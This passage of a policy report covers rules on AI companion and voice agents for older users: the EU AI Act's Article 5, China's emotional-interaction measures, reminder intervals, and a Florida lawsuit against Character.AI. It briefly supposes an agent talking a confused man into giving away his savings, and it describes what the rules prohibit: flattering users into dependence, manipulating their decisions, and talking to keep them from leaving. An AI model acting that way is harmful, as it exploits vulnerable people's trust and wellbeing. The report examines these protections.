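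Article 5 goes beyond disclosure by banning AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability if this materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this. An agent that talks a confused man into giving away his savings could well break this rule, even if it tells him every morning that it is a machine. An affectionate voice alone probably would not, though it is unclear when emotional dependence becomes significant harm.

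China's measures give the most attention to older users. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and provide sustained emotional interaction, including by voice. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must guide older people in healthy use, display safety warnings prominently, and respond promptly when they ask for help. They must not flatter users into dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. Users must be able to leave by voice command, and the agent must not keep talking to stop them from leaving. If a service closes, the company must give advance notice where possible, but the measures don't set a notice period.

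In Article 6, the regulators also encourage companies to expand into companionship for older people, as the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) shows. The measures exclude question-answering services and work assistants that involve no sustained emotional interaction, so it is not entirely clear whether they cover general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao, which most of the AI users in the Guangzhou survey turned to for company.

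China requires services to remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use. New York requires them to repeat their notice after three hours. These reminders would miss most of the older users described here. Six of the eight people who tried MindTalker used it for less than two hours in the entire month, and CareCall's conversations last two or three minutes. For someone with a poor memory, the time since the last notice matters more than the length of the conversation.

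A company whose voice agent gives every notice the law requires could still be sued over what the agent says afterwards. 段 and colleagues report that a federal court in Florida allowed a case against the companion service Character.AI to proceed on the basis that the app's design may have been defective.
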